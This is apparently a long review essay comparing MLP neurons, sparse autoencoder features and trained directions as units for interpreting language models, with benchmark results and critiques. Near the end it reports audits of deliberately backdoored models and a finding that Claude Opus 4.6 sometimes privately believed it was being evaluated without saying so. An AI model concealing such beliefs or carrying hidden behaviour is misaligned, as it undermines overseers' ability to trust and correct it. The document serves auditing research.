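Most circuit studies choose units with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other, calculates how sensitive m is to the unit at each step, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which required ten backward passes through the model. The estimates can also be noisy in deep models.

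RelP, which Arora's team and another group developed at about the same time, needs one backward pass. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers while it calculates the gradients. Llama's activation function shows why that can help:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

The function x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and grows with x, reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at x = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient assigns the input zero contribution, even though the input produces an output of −0.28. RelP freezes σ at its current value of 0.22 and recovers the whole contribution, −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28. It freezes attention weights and normalisation factors in the same way. These simplifications affect only the choice of units, because the researchers tested the finished circuits on the original model.

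With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAEs closed. RelP helped the SAEs for MLP outputs only slightly. The evaluation also allowed an SAE circuit to include the SAE's reconstruction error as one unit, which nobody can interpret, whereas a neuron circuit has no reconstruction error.

These results are about size, and a circuit of only 200 neurons could still make no sense to a reader. Whether a subject is singular or plural is also very simple to trace. Arora and colleagues therefore also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had studied with transcoder features in 2025. On this question they found 257 neurons with high attribution in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked out 23 whose existing automated descriptions were particularly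 meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories Anthropic's researchers had found using a different model and a different unit.

Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

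The interventions are good evidence that these neurons do what their group names suggest. But the picture is tidy partly because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. The descriptions also don't always fit the groups. One of the three "say Austin" neurons, for example, is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

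### Cammarata takes back the canonical example

Nick Cammarata helped make the case against neurons as a co-author of "Zoom In" and OpenAI's labelling project. In October 2026 he, now at Goodfire, withdrew much of that case in an essay he calls informal and a working hypothesis.

"Zoom In" had presented the car and dog circuit as an example of superposition. In the essay, Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. He regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and composition, in which later neurons build on the output of earlier ones, and says he knows of no other published circuit of the same shape. This removes the only circuit that "Zoom In" offered as evidence for superposition, but it does not show whether other networks use superposition.

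He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes it detects a V shape they share. "Zoom In" had rejected a shared feature because the optimised pictures showed cat parts and car parts separately, and the V-shape explanation would have to account for those pictures too.

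The new experiments are more persuasive than the rereading. Cammarata and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

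Older evidence from the original network fits Cammarata's view less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAEs trained on the network's early layers. They found curve detectors that no single neuron had shown, and they split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. The extra curve detectors are weak evidence against Cammarata, because a curve can have any orientation and a larger dictionary can always fit another detector between two neighbours. The split neurons are harder to dismiss, because his architectural explanation concerns the late layers and these neurons were in the early ones.

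### Ninety per cent of what?

For language models, Cammarata gives figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The comparable figure from the OpenAI project was 1.7% of neurons.

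Counting poles instead of neurons already makes the units simpler. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative counts as two clean poles, while an older study might have counted it as one polysemantic neuron.

The result also depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Cammarata says the share of neurons that respond to a single thing varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what the researcher regards as a single thing. He included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

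Some neurons appeared to have extra functions only because of faults in the tool. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training from what it already detects. One neuron began with the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Its history shows how the two came to share a neuron, and that the network didn't combine them arbitrarily. But anyone interpreting the finished model still has to know about both. A person can also find a chain of associations between almost any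 two topics, so there is a danger of seeing such histories everywhere. Following the neuron through training, as Cammarata did, is a much better test than constructing the chain afterwards.

The news report also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of leading models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Hilton's claim is compatible with the 90% figure, since someone can know what most words in a book mean without following its argument.

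### Goodfire's measurements

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and replaced much of this judgement with measurement. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which also comes from Goodfire, so it doesn't independently confirm the essay.

The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

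That small rise matters more than it sounds, because loss falls very slowly late in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by another Goodfire team, describes a much smaller model with a normal loss of 2.71. Altering the model raised its loss by 4.8% to 2.84, the level it had reached after 27% of its training. The relationship between loss and training progress may be quite different for a large model, but the discarded activations probably carry some real information.

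Tigges and colleagues then switched to tracing which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar traces into "modes". A mode is a computational role, and the texts that belong to it need not look alike. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that had a much larger effect on the model than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

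AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted strong activations token by token. Using its predictions in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
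- **Writing new text.** From the descriptions, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A description that mentions only Colorado would do well on it, because random text seldom mentions Colorado or tornadoes and the tornado mode is rare. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would better test whether the description is precise. Simulation is more demanding, since a vague description can't predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word. The third test is convincing because a model that had misunderstood a neuron would be unlikely to write text that excites it more than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. But success shows only that the description captures something that strongly excites the neuron, and other things may excite it too.

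The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons also exert most of their influence at these extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. This gives the researchers a reason to neglect weak activations, which Anthropic's 2023 scoring of neurons included.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Nearly all earlier labels described what makes a neuron fire. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead studied the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to read these vectors as words.

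One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, because it fires for unrelated topics. The automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap use such cases to answer three objections to neurons as a unit of analysis. The first is that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The second is that layers might represent the same concept differently, as the tuned lens seemed to suggest. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third is that facts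 are spread over many neurons. They accept this, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. A neuron always writes along one fixed line, so its output is bound to look more uniform than its inputs. The lens also describes that output in vocabulary tokens, and "John" is a single token whichever John the text is about. If the model later has to distinguish the two Johns, the information must come from elsewhere. Still, the study shows convincingly that a label based only on inputs can miss the simplest description of a neuron. In a second part, Shone and Dunlap test neurons in safety work.

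### More neurons for larger models

Goodfire measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply.

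| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers don't contradict Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 neurons. Choosing between "is" and "are" isolates one decision, and everything the two sentences share cancels out. Predicting every token of ordinary text nearly as well as before requires whatever the model knows about each token. The study counts neurons without examining what they mean, so it can't show that any are unreadable. It does show that even if every neuron were readable, a large model's work on a single token wouldn't be, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions.

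The study also repeated the count on Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparse, but a good deal less so than first reported.

Another objection is that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a neuron fires on any capitalised word, but the router sends its expert only tokens from place names, the neuron will look like a detector of place names. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting similar items, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much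 of the apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens first.

Whether that counts against neurons depends on what one wants to know. In normal use, the router never sends the other capitalised words to the neuron, so the neuron's role in the model is narrow. That narrowness comes from the neuron and the router together, so the result shouldn't be carried over to models without a router. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on what the token is, and it can't explain the audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model.

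testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a question about the text. People want to interpret models largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little about the cases that matter most. The post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should say more about what the model will do than the prompt itself does.

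The objection has a precedent in BERT, where the entries of a vector seemed to change meaning from one collection of text to another. Goodfire's synthetic passages go beyond existing text, but a passage written to fit a description is unlikely to reveal what the description left out.

### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons don't refute superposition, because the hypothesis is about the number of concepts relative to the number of dimensions. A network could have readable neurons in its MLP blocks and still have overlapping concepts in the residual stream. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as separate ideas.

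Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this position for well-trained models that are close to their full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A method called parameter decomposition yielded fewer working parts in the MLP blocks of a small model than the model has neurons.

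Parameter decomposition takes the weights as its starting point and makes no use of a dictionary of activations. Linsefors is a co-author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which introduces the version in question. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces:

W ≈ a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + a₃b₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the input along one direction, b, and writes the result along another, a. (A neuron's row of W₂ is also a piece of this kind: it reads one activation and writes one vector. Splitting the matrix into neurons is therefore one possible answer, but the method is free to find others.) A second network learns to predict, for every token, how necessary each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pursues four aims at once:

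1. The pieces should add up to the original weights.
2. As few of them as possible should be necessary on any one token.
3. The model's output should stay the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is partly or wholly removed. The program searches for the combinations that do most harm, and trains against those.
4. Each piece should be simple, so a penalty discourages pieces that are necessary on many different inputs.

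Goodfire's plain-language *Paper Summary* describes the aim of the third condition as removing "Paris is the capital of France" from the weights without harm when a prompt is unrelated to Paris.

The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions and its MLP blocks have 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 neurons, so 16 neurons write into the stream for every dimension, which illustrates why compression matters more in the stream. The decomposition could have used 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were in use at the end of training, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position. The 9,972 subcomponents cover all 24 matrices, including those of the attention blocks, and are still fewer than the MLP neurons. If the neurons were storing many overlapping computations, we would expect the method to find more subcomponents than neurons.

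The count is suggestive, but the method can undercount. Two unrelated computations that share an input or output direction can add up to a single piece that still looks simple. The paper describes a toy network that fits 64 separate circuits into layers only 21 units wide. According to the paper, minimising the number of necessary pieces does not push the method to divide eight combined pieces into the 64 original ones. The fourth condition is meant to counter this, but the researchers saw signs that some decompositions still merged unrelated computations. A low count could therefore mean either that there is no superposition or that the method failed to separate the superposed computations.

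The decomposition is also incomplete. When the researchers removed unnecessary pieces, the model performed only as well as it had after 8–27% of its training, depending on the removal method. The decomposition may be missing rare mechanisms. Finding a small number of parts also doesn't show that those parts are neurons. The same summary, six months before the companion paper, says that MLP neurons often do not correspond cleanly to interpretable roles.

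Researchers at Anthropic, too, still start from the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. The paper studies a problem that would remain even with perfect features. Features in different layers communicate through the narrow residual stream, so two unrelated features can appear strongly connected. Linsefors also considers the residual stream crowded but disagrees with Turner and colleagues about the neurons.

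### Models, instruments and the meaning of "one job"

Between 2020 and 2026, the models changed, the instruments improved, and researchers adopted a different standard for what counts as one job. In a few comparisons, only one of these three changed.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entries and neurons (Arora and colleagues) | Model, task, attribution method | Object measured | Circuits about 100 times smaller |
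| Integrated gradients and RelP (Arora and colleagues) | Model, task, neurons | Attribution method | Gap with SAEs closes, at about 200 neurons |
| Old and improved InceptionV1 (Cammarata) | Size and training data | Architecture | Readable neurons in the last layer go from almost none to 99–100% |
| The "John" neuron (Shone and Dunlap) | Model, neuron, inputs | What counts as its meaning | Two unrelated topics become one word |
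| GPT-2 XL in 2023 and Qwen3-32B in 2026 (Cammarata) | Very little | All three | From 1.7% of neurons to about 90% of poles |

For the image network, the architecture probably explains most of the change. When Cammarata retrained the original design, the late layers came out messy again, so better tools alone would not have made them clean. But he could follow even their least readable neurons as they grew into neighbouring concepts, so the instruments explain part of the original verdict that these layers were incoherent.

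Weak instruments explain nearly all of the apparent disadvantage of neurons in circuit size. Arora and colleagues left Llama unchanged but measured neuron activations before the down projection, and the disadvantage disappeared. This is the clearest case of a tool leading researchers to a false conclusion about a network, and anyone could have checked the choice of baseline that caused it. The same mistake doesn't explain every earlier comparison, because Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model also used activations from before the down projection, and its neurons still scored far worse than its dictionary features.

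The jump from 1.7% to about 90% is the hardest to divide among its causes. OpenAI's experiments showed that better labels and different activation functions each raised neurons' scores, so both the instruments and the models contributed. But the two percentages measure different things. The first required a written description to predict activations, while the second accepts related offshoots, gives more weight to strong activations and treats the two signs separately. The new standard probably accounts for a large part of the difference, perhaps the largest. Running Goodfire's tools on GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI's original scoring on Qwen3-32B, would show how large. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

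The new standard is reasonable for studying circuits. "Zoom In" called polysemantic neurons a problem because they made it impossible to follow the connections in a circuit, and for that purpose a neuron's role matters more than whether its inputs look alike. A researcher tracing how Llama produces the word "John" can treat the neuron in layer 28 as one unit with one role. But a researcher who uses the same neuron to detect texts about password cracking will keep getting false positives from the Gospels.

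## Which unit does best when several are tested on the same task?

A neuron can be easy to interpret and still work poorly for a particular task. Since 2025, several teams have compared how well different units perform the same task. The rankings depend heavily on whether the task is to detect a concept, steer a model towards it, locate a step in a computation, or find something researchers hadn't thought to look for.

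### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE entries. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express each concept, and Gemma wrote ordinary texts without it. Methods that need labels trained on 144 of these examples per concept. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense, so that a detector couldn't succeed by spotting the word alone.

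The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it relies on | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | One direction, from labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | One direction, from labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
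| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both jobs at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Instructions to a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled examples | One dictionary feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Word counts in the text | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, entry chosen by its Neuronpedia label | One dictionary feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | Small trained changes to the weights | – | 0.615 |

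SAE features seem poor at detecting concepts when researchers choose them by their published labels. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, the gap to the top method shrank by about nine tenths. The dictionary was the same both times, so most of the SAE's disadvantage came from choosing the wrong feature for the concept.

The test was also fairly easy, since counting words worked almost as well as reading activations. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, a method trained on them could learn differences in style as well as the concept. This may have given trained methods an advantage over an SAE entry chosen by its label, which was not fitted to the examples.

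In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where SAE features should help. For example, a probe with few training examples might do better if it could start from ready-made concepts. They assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and mainly studied layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe received the whole activation vector at the last token, while an SAE probe received only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

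The researchers then imagined someone who tries several kinds of probe on each dataset, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options would slightly lower the average score. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when there were very few examples or when one class was rare. They also failed to beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

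They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One dataset asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE entry scored 0.99 on this task in English, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. Its label mentions living rooms, but the entry mostly responds to the English phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how an unequal comparison can make SAEs look better. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token and the other methods still read only the last one, then fell to 8.7% when the other methods could also combine information from every token. The researchers write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they saw this pattern repeatedly, although they had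 wanted SAEs to win.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Linear probes also take little compute to train. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

None of these three studies tested MLP neurons as detectors. Shone and Dunlap did so in the second part of their study, using open models. They chose the neurons without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected them using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promote according to the Jacobian lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained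 on labelled examples. The comparison with classifiers is deliberately unequal, because it measures how much a researcher loses by having no labels.

When researchers can define a concept and supply examples of it, a direction trained on those examples is therefore the best choice among the units these studies tested. This result gives little evidence about how the network is organised, because training fits the direction to the test, while an SAE entry or a neuron exists before anyone has chosen the concept.

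### Steering towards a concept

In the steering half of AxBench, Gemma answers ordinary instructions while each method pushes it towards a concept. A language model then gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with no points in one category scores 0, even if it does well in the others, so a method can't score well by making the model talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score.

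In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that separates two sets of texts doesn't necessarily make the model write about the concept. ReFT-r1 steered much better because its training also rewards directions that make the model produce texts with the concept. Because all of these methods, including the SAE, steer by adding one direction at the same layer, AxBench compares ways of finding a direction more than kinds of unit.

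Prompting beat every method that changes activations, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention a concept. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.63 and 0.40 for ReFT-r1.

Choosing SAE entries by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering, and Wu and colleagues accept that shallow automated labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a different, supervised procedure to select and label the entries. SAEs then came close to LoRA's reference score on the same benchmark, where LoRA had originally scored nearly four times as high as the SAE. This supports the view that dictionaries contain directions suitable for steering and that the original test often failed to find them. But relying on supervision gives up one of the SAE's main advantages over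 the methods that had beaten it.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by the words they promote and found that these neurons steered about as well as trained methods. Labels for SAE features usually describe the text that activates a feature, which may be one reason they were poor guides to steering in AxBench. However, the two studies use different scoring scales, so their results can't show that neurons steer better than SAE features.

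### Locating a variable inside a computation

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. A causal variable is an intermediate result in a small program that the researchers write to describe how a model might solve a task. For addition, the program has a variable for the carried one. The test asks which unit in the language model plays the same role:

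1. The program receives 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The researchers replace its carry with the value from 30 + 47, which is 0. The program now answers 32 instead of 42.
2. The language model also receives 17 + 25. The researchers replace the units that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47.
3. If the language model also answers 32, the two agree. The score is the percentage of such pairs on which they agree.

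Different units enter this test through a function F, which rewrites an activation vector h in new coordinates:

h′ = F⁻¹(F(h), with the selected coordinates taken from F(h_c))

Here h_c is the activation for the second sum, and F⁻¹ converts the result back into an activation. If F leaves the vector unchanged, the coordinates are the vector's own entries. F can also be a rotation or the encoder of an SAE. For an SAE, F⁻¹ is the decoder, which reverses the encoder only approximately.

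The benchmark compares five methods. The simplest replaces the whole vector. Three others each learn from labelled examples which coordinates to replace, using the vector's entries, its principal components (the axes along which activations vary most) or SAE features as the coordinates. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the directions themselves from the examples. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, first averaged over all layers and then at the best layer.

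| Unit | Letter of the right option | Position of the right option | Carried one | A city's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 88 / 99 | 74 / 84 | 54 / 65 | 75 / 83 |
| Entries of the vector | 85 / 100 | 69 / 82 | 47 / 58 | 68 / 80 |
| Principal components | 84 / 100 | 72 / 83 | 37 / 56 | 62 / 74 |
| SAE features | 74 / 94 | 55 / 67 | 38 / 55 | 64 / 72 |
| Whole vector | 68 / 100 | 47 / 72 | 35 / 45 | 53 / 62 |

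The first two columns come from multiple-choice science questions. At the best layer, replacing the whole vector transfers the letter every time, because the vector already contains the finished answer. Replacing the whole vector works less well for position, where the model must adopt the position of the right option from another question but keep the letters of the original question. The ranking of units therefore depends on the variable and on whether researchers report the best layer or the average.

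SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than ordinary entries in all 16 comparisons that included both, across two models. This part of the benchmark is fairer than AxBench because the two units come from the same activations and both methods select coordinates using the same labelled examples. However, the score doesn't reflect how many coordinates each method selects, so a method that needs three features gets no advantage over one that needs a thousand entries.

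According to the abstract, SAE features are no better than "neurons", but a footnote defines a neuron as any entry of any internal vector. For the tasks in the table, these were entries of the residual stream, and the benchmark did not test the hidden units of MLP blocks. A reader who takes "neuron" in Tigges and colleagues' narrower sense would therefore draw a conclusion about a unit that was not tested.

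The actual result is in one way more disappointing for SAEs, because their features were trained to be meaningful and still did worse than the entries of the residual stream, which have no privileged status. However, a method that can combine many entries may isolate a variable even if no single entry means anything. The test measures whether the selected group contains the variable, so the readability of its members doesn't affect the score.

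Mueller and colleagues infer from DAS's lead that directions are generally better units than single entries. The lead shows that some useful directions do not lie along the axes, but DAS can also fit its directions to the labelled examples, while the other methods can only select from existing coordinates. The researchers treat DAS's score as a reference level for methods that find their units without fitting them to labelled examples.

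### How a benchmark defines the right answer

To score units, a benchmark's designers must decide in advance which variables the model contains. No unit located the carried one in addition well. Gemma-2's scores were at chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that linear units can't capture. In the first case, every unit would score badly however good it was, because the benchmark assumes the method of addition taught in school and the models may use a different one.

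A later competition on the same benchmark supports the second possibility for at least some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions or small neural networks during training. But a higher score from these methods is weaker evidence about the model because, like flexible probes, they may construct the variable instead of finding it.

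The benchmark's circuit track depends on a choice of unit in a different way. It measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, over many circuit sizes:

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections. A distance of 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits had a distance of 0.74. Circuits built by selecting whole components with one version of integrated gradients had a distance of 0.19, and those built with a similar method that selected individual connections had a distance of 0.01.

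Much of that difference probably comes from how the benchmark measures circuit size. When a circuit includes a component, the benchmark counts all of that component's outgoing connections. If 50 later components could read a head's output but only one of them matters for the task, a circuit made of connections includes one connection for this step, while a circuit made of components includes all 50. The component circuit may describe the head's role just as well, but it will always count as larger. Components could do better on another measure, such as the number of parts a person has to understand.

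The benchmark also favours methods whose interventions resemble its own. To test a circuit, it replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from another input. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one attribution method scored 0.03 (lower is better) when it used the same replacement to choose connections, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected such a difference because the first version is closer to the test. Arora and colleagues used average activations when they found that neurons and SAE features give circuits of similar size, so their results can't be ranked directly against the benchmark's.

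### Features and MLP neurons in factual recall

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionary features with MLP neurons and reports that features have more influence on whether a model expresses a fact, are easier to interpret, and distinguish more clearly between related and unrelated facts. An editing method based on features also did better than neuron-based methods at erasing private information from models.

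These findings compare features with neurons, not with directions trained on labels, so they are consistent with the results on probes. They conflict with the more favourable view of neurons from 2026, but there are two reasons for caution. A dictionary feature can combine many neurons, so suppressing one feature may change hundreds of activations, while suppressing one neuron changes only one. Suppressing equal numbers of features and neurons therefore doesn't make the interventions equal in size. The sparsity penalty also makes a clean separation between facts more likely.

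The result on private information is more persuasive because erasing information is useful in itself, whether or not a person finds the unit readable. The experiment would be worth repeating with newer ways of choosing neurons, such as RelP attribution.

### Finding something nobody thought to look for

Probes, differences of means and DAS all require a researcher to name a concept and provide examples. Wu and colleagues point out that SAEs do not, and many researchers consider this the best argument for them. An SAE's dictionary offers thousands of labelled entries before a researcher has chosen a concept to look for. The researcher can run two sets of texts through the model, rank the entries by how much their activity differs, and read the labels at the top of the list. An entry is useful here if it gives the researcher a hypothesis to test with a probe, even if it isn't an accurate detector.

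In one of two examples from Kantamneni and colleagues, a dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE entry that mostly responds to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with a score of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A classifier could therefore do well on the dataset without detecting anything about how ChatGPT writes.

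The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but did not match many of the labels, and inspection showed that those labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of a sample of the labels. On sentences with disputed labels, this single entry was much more accurate than logistic regression, although both had learned from the same faulty data.

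The researchers later used logistic regression to find both problems too. This weakens the claim that only an SAE could have revealed them, but by then they knew what to look for. A more lasting difference, they note, is that a classifier returns one direction that mixes everything separating two groups, while a dictionary can list several differences separately. The dictionary's practical advantage is that sites such as Neuronpedia already have the labels.

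The argument applies to any unit that researchers can find and describe without labelled examples, so it doesn't favour SAEs over neurons. Neurons have a particular advantage for studying how finetuning changes a model, because researchers can compare each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Features from separately trained SAEs only partly match, which makes such comparisons harder. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models deliberately trained to have faults, such as backdoors, and report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

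They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A benchmark that only measured whether the models still answered correctly would not have revealed this.

Prose descriptions of whole activations also need no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested them on an auditing benchmark in which AI agents must work out how someone has deliberately misaligned a model. Agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

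Such tests still need a known answer, so they cover only the kinds of behaviour that researchers thought to plant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a behaviour that nobody planted. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods.

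## Have tools steered the field toward particular hypotheses?

Since 2020, many interpretability researchers have moved from neurons to dictionary features, and some have moved back. No unit does best on every task, so performance alone doesn't explain these moves. Tools may be part of the reason.

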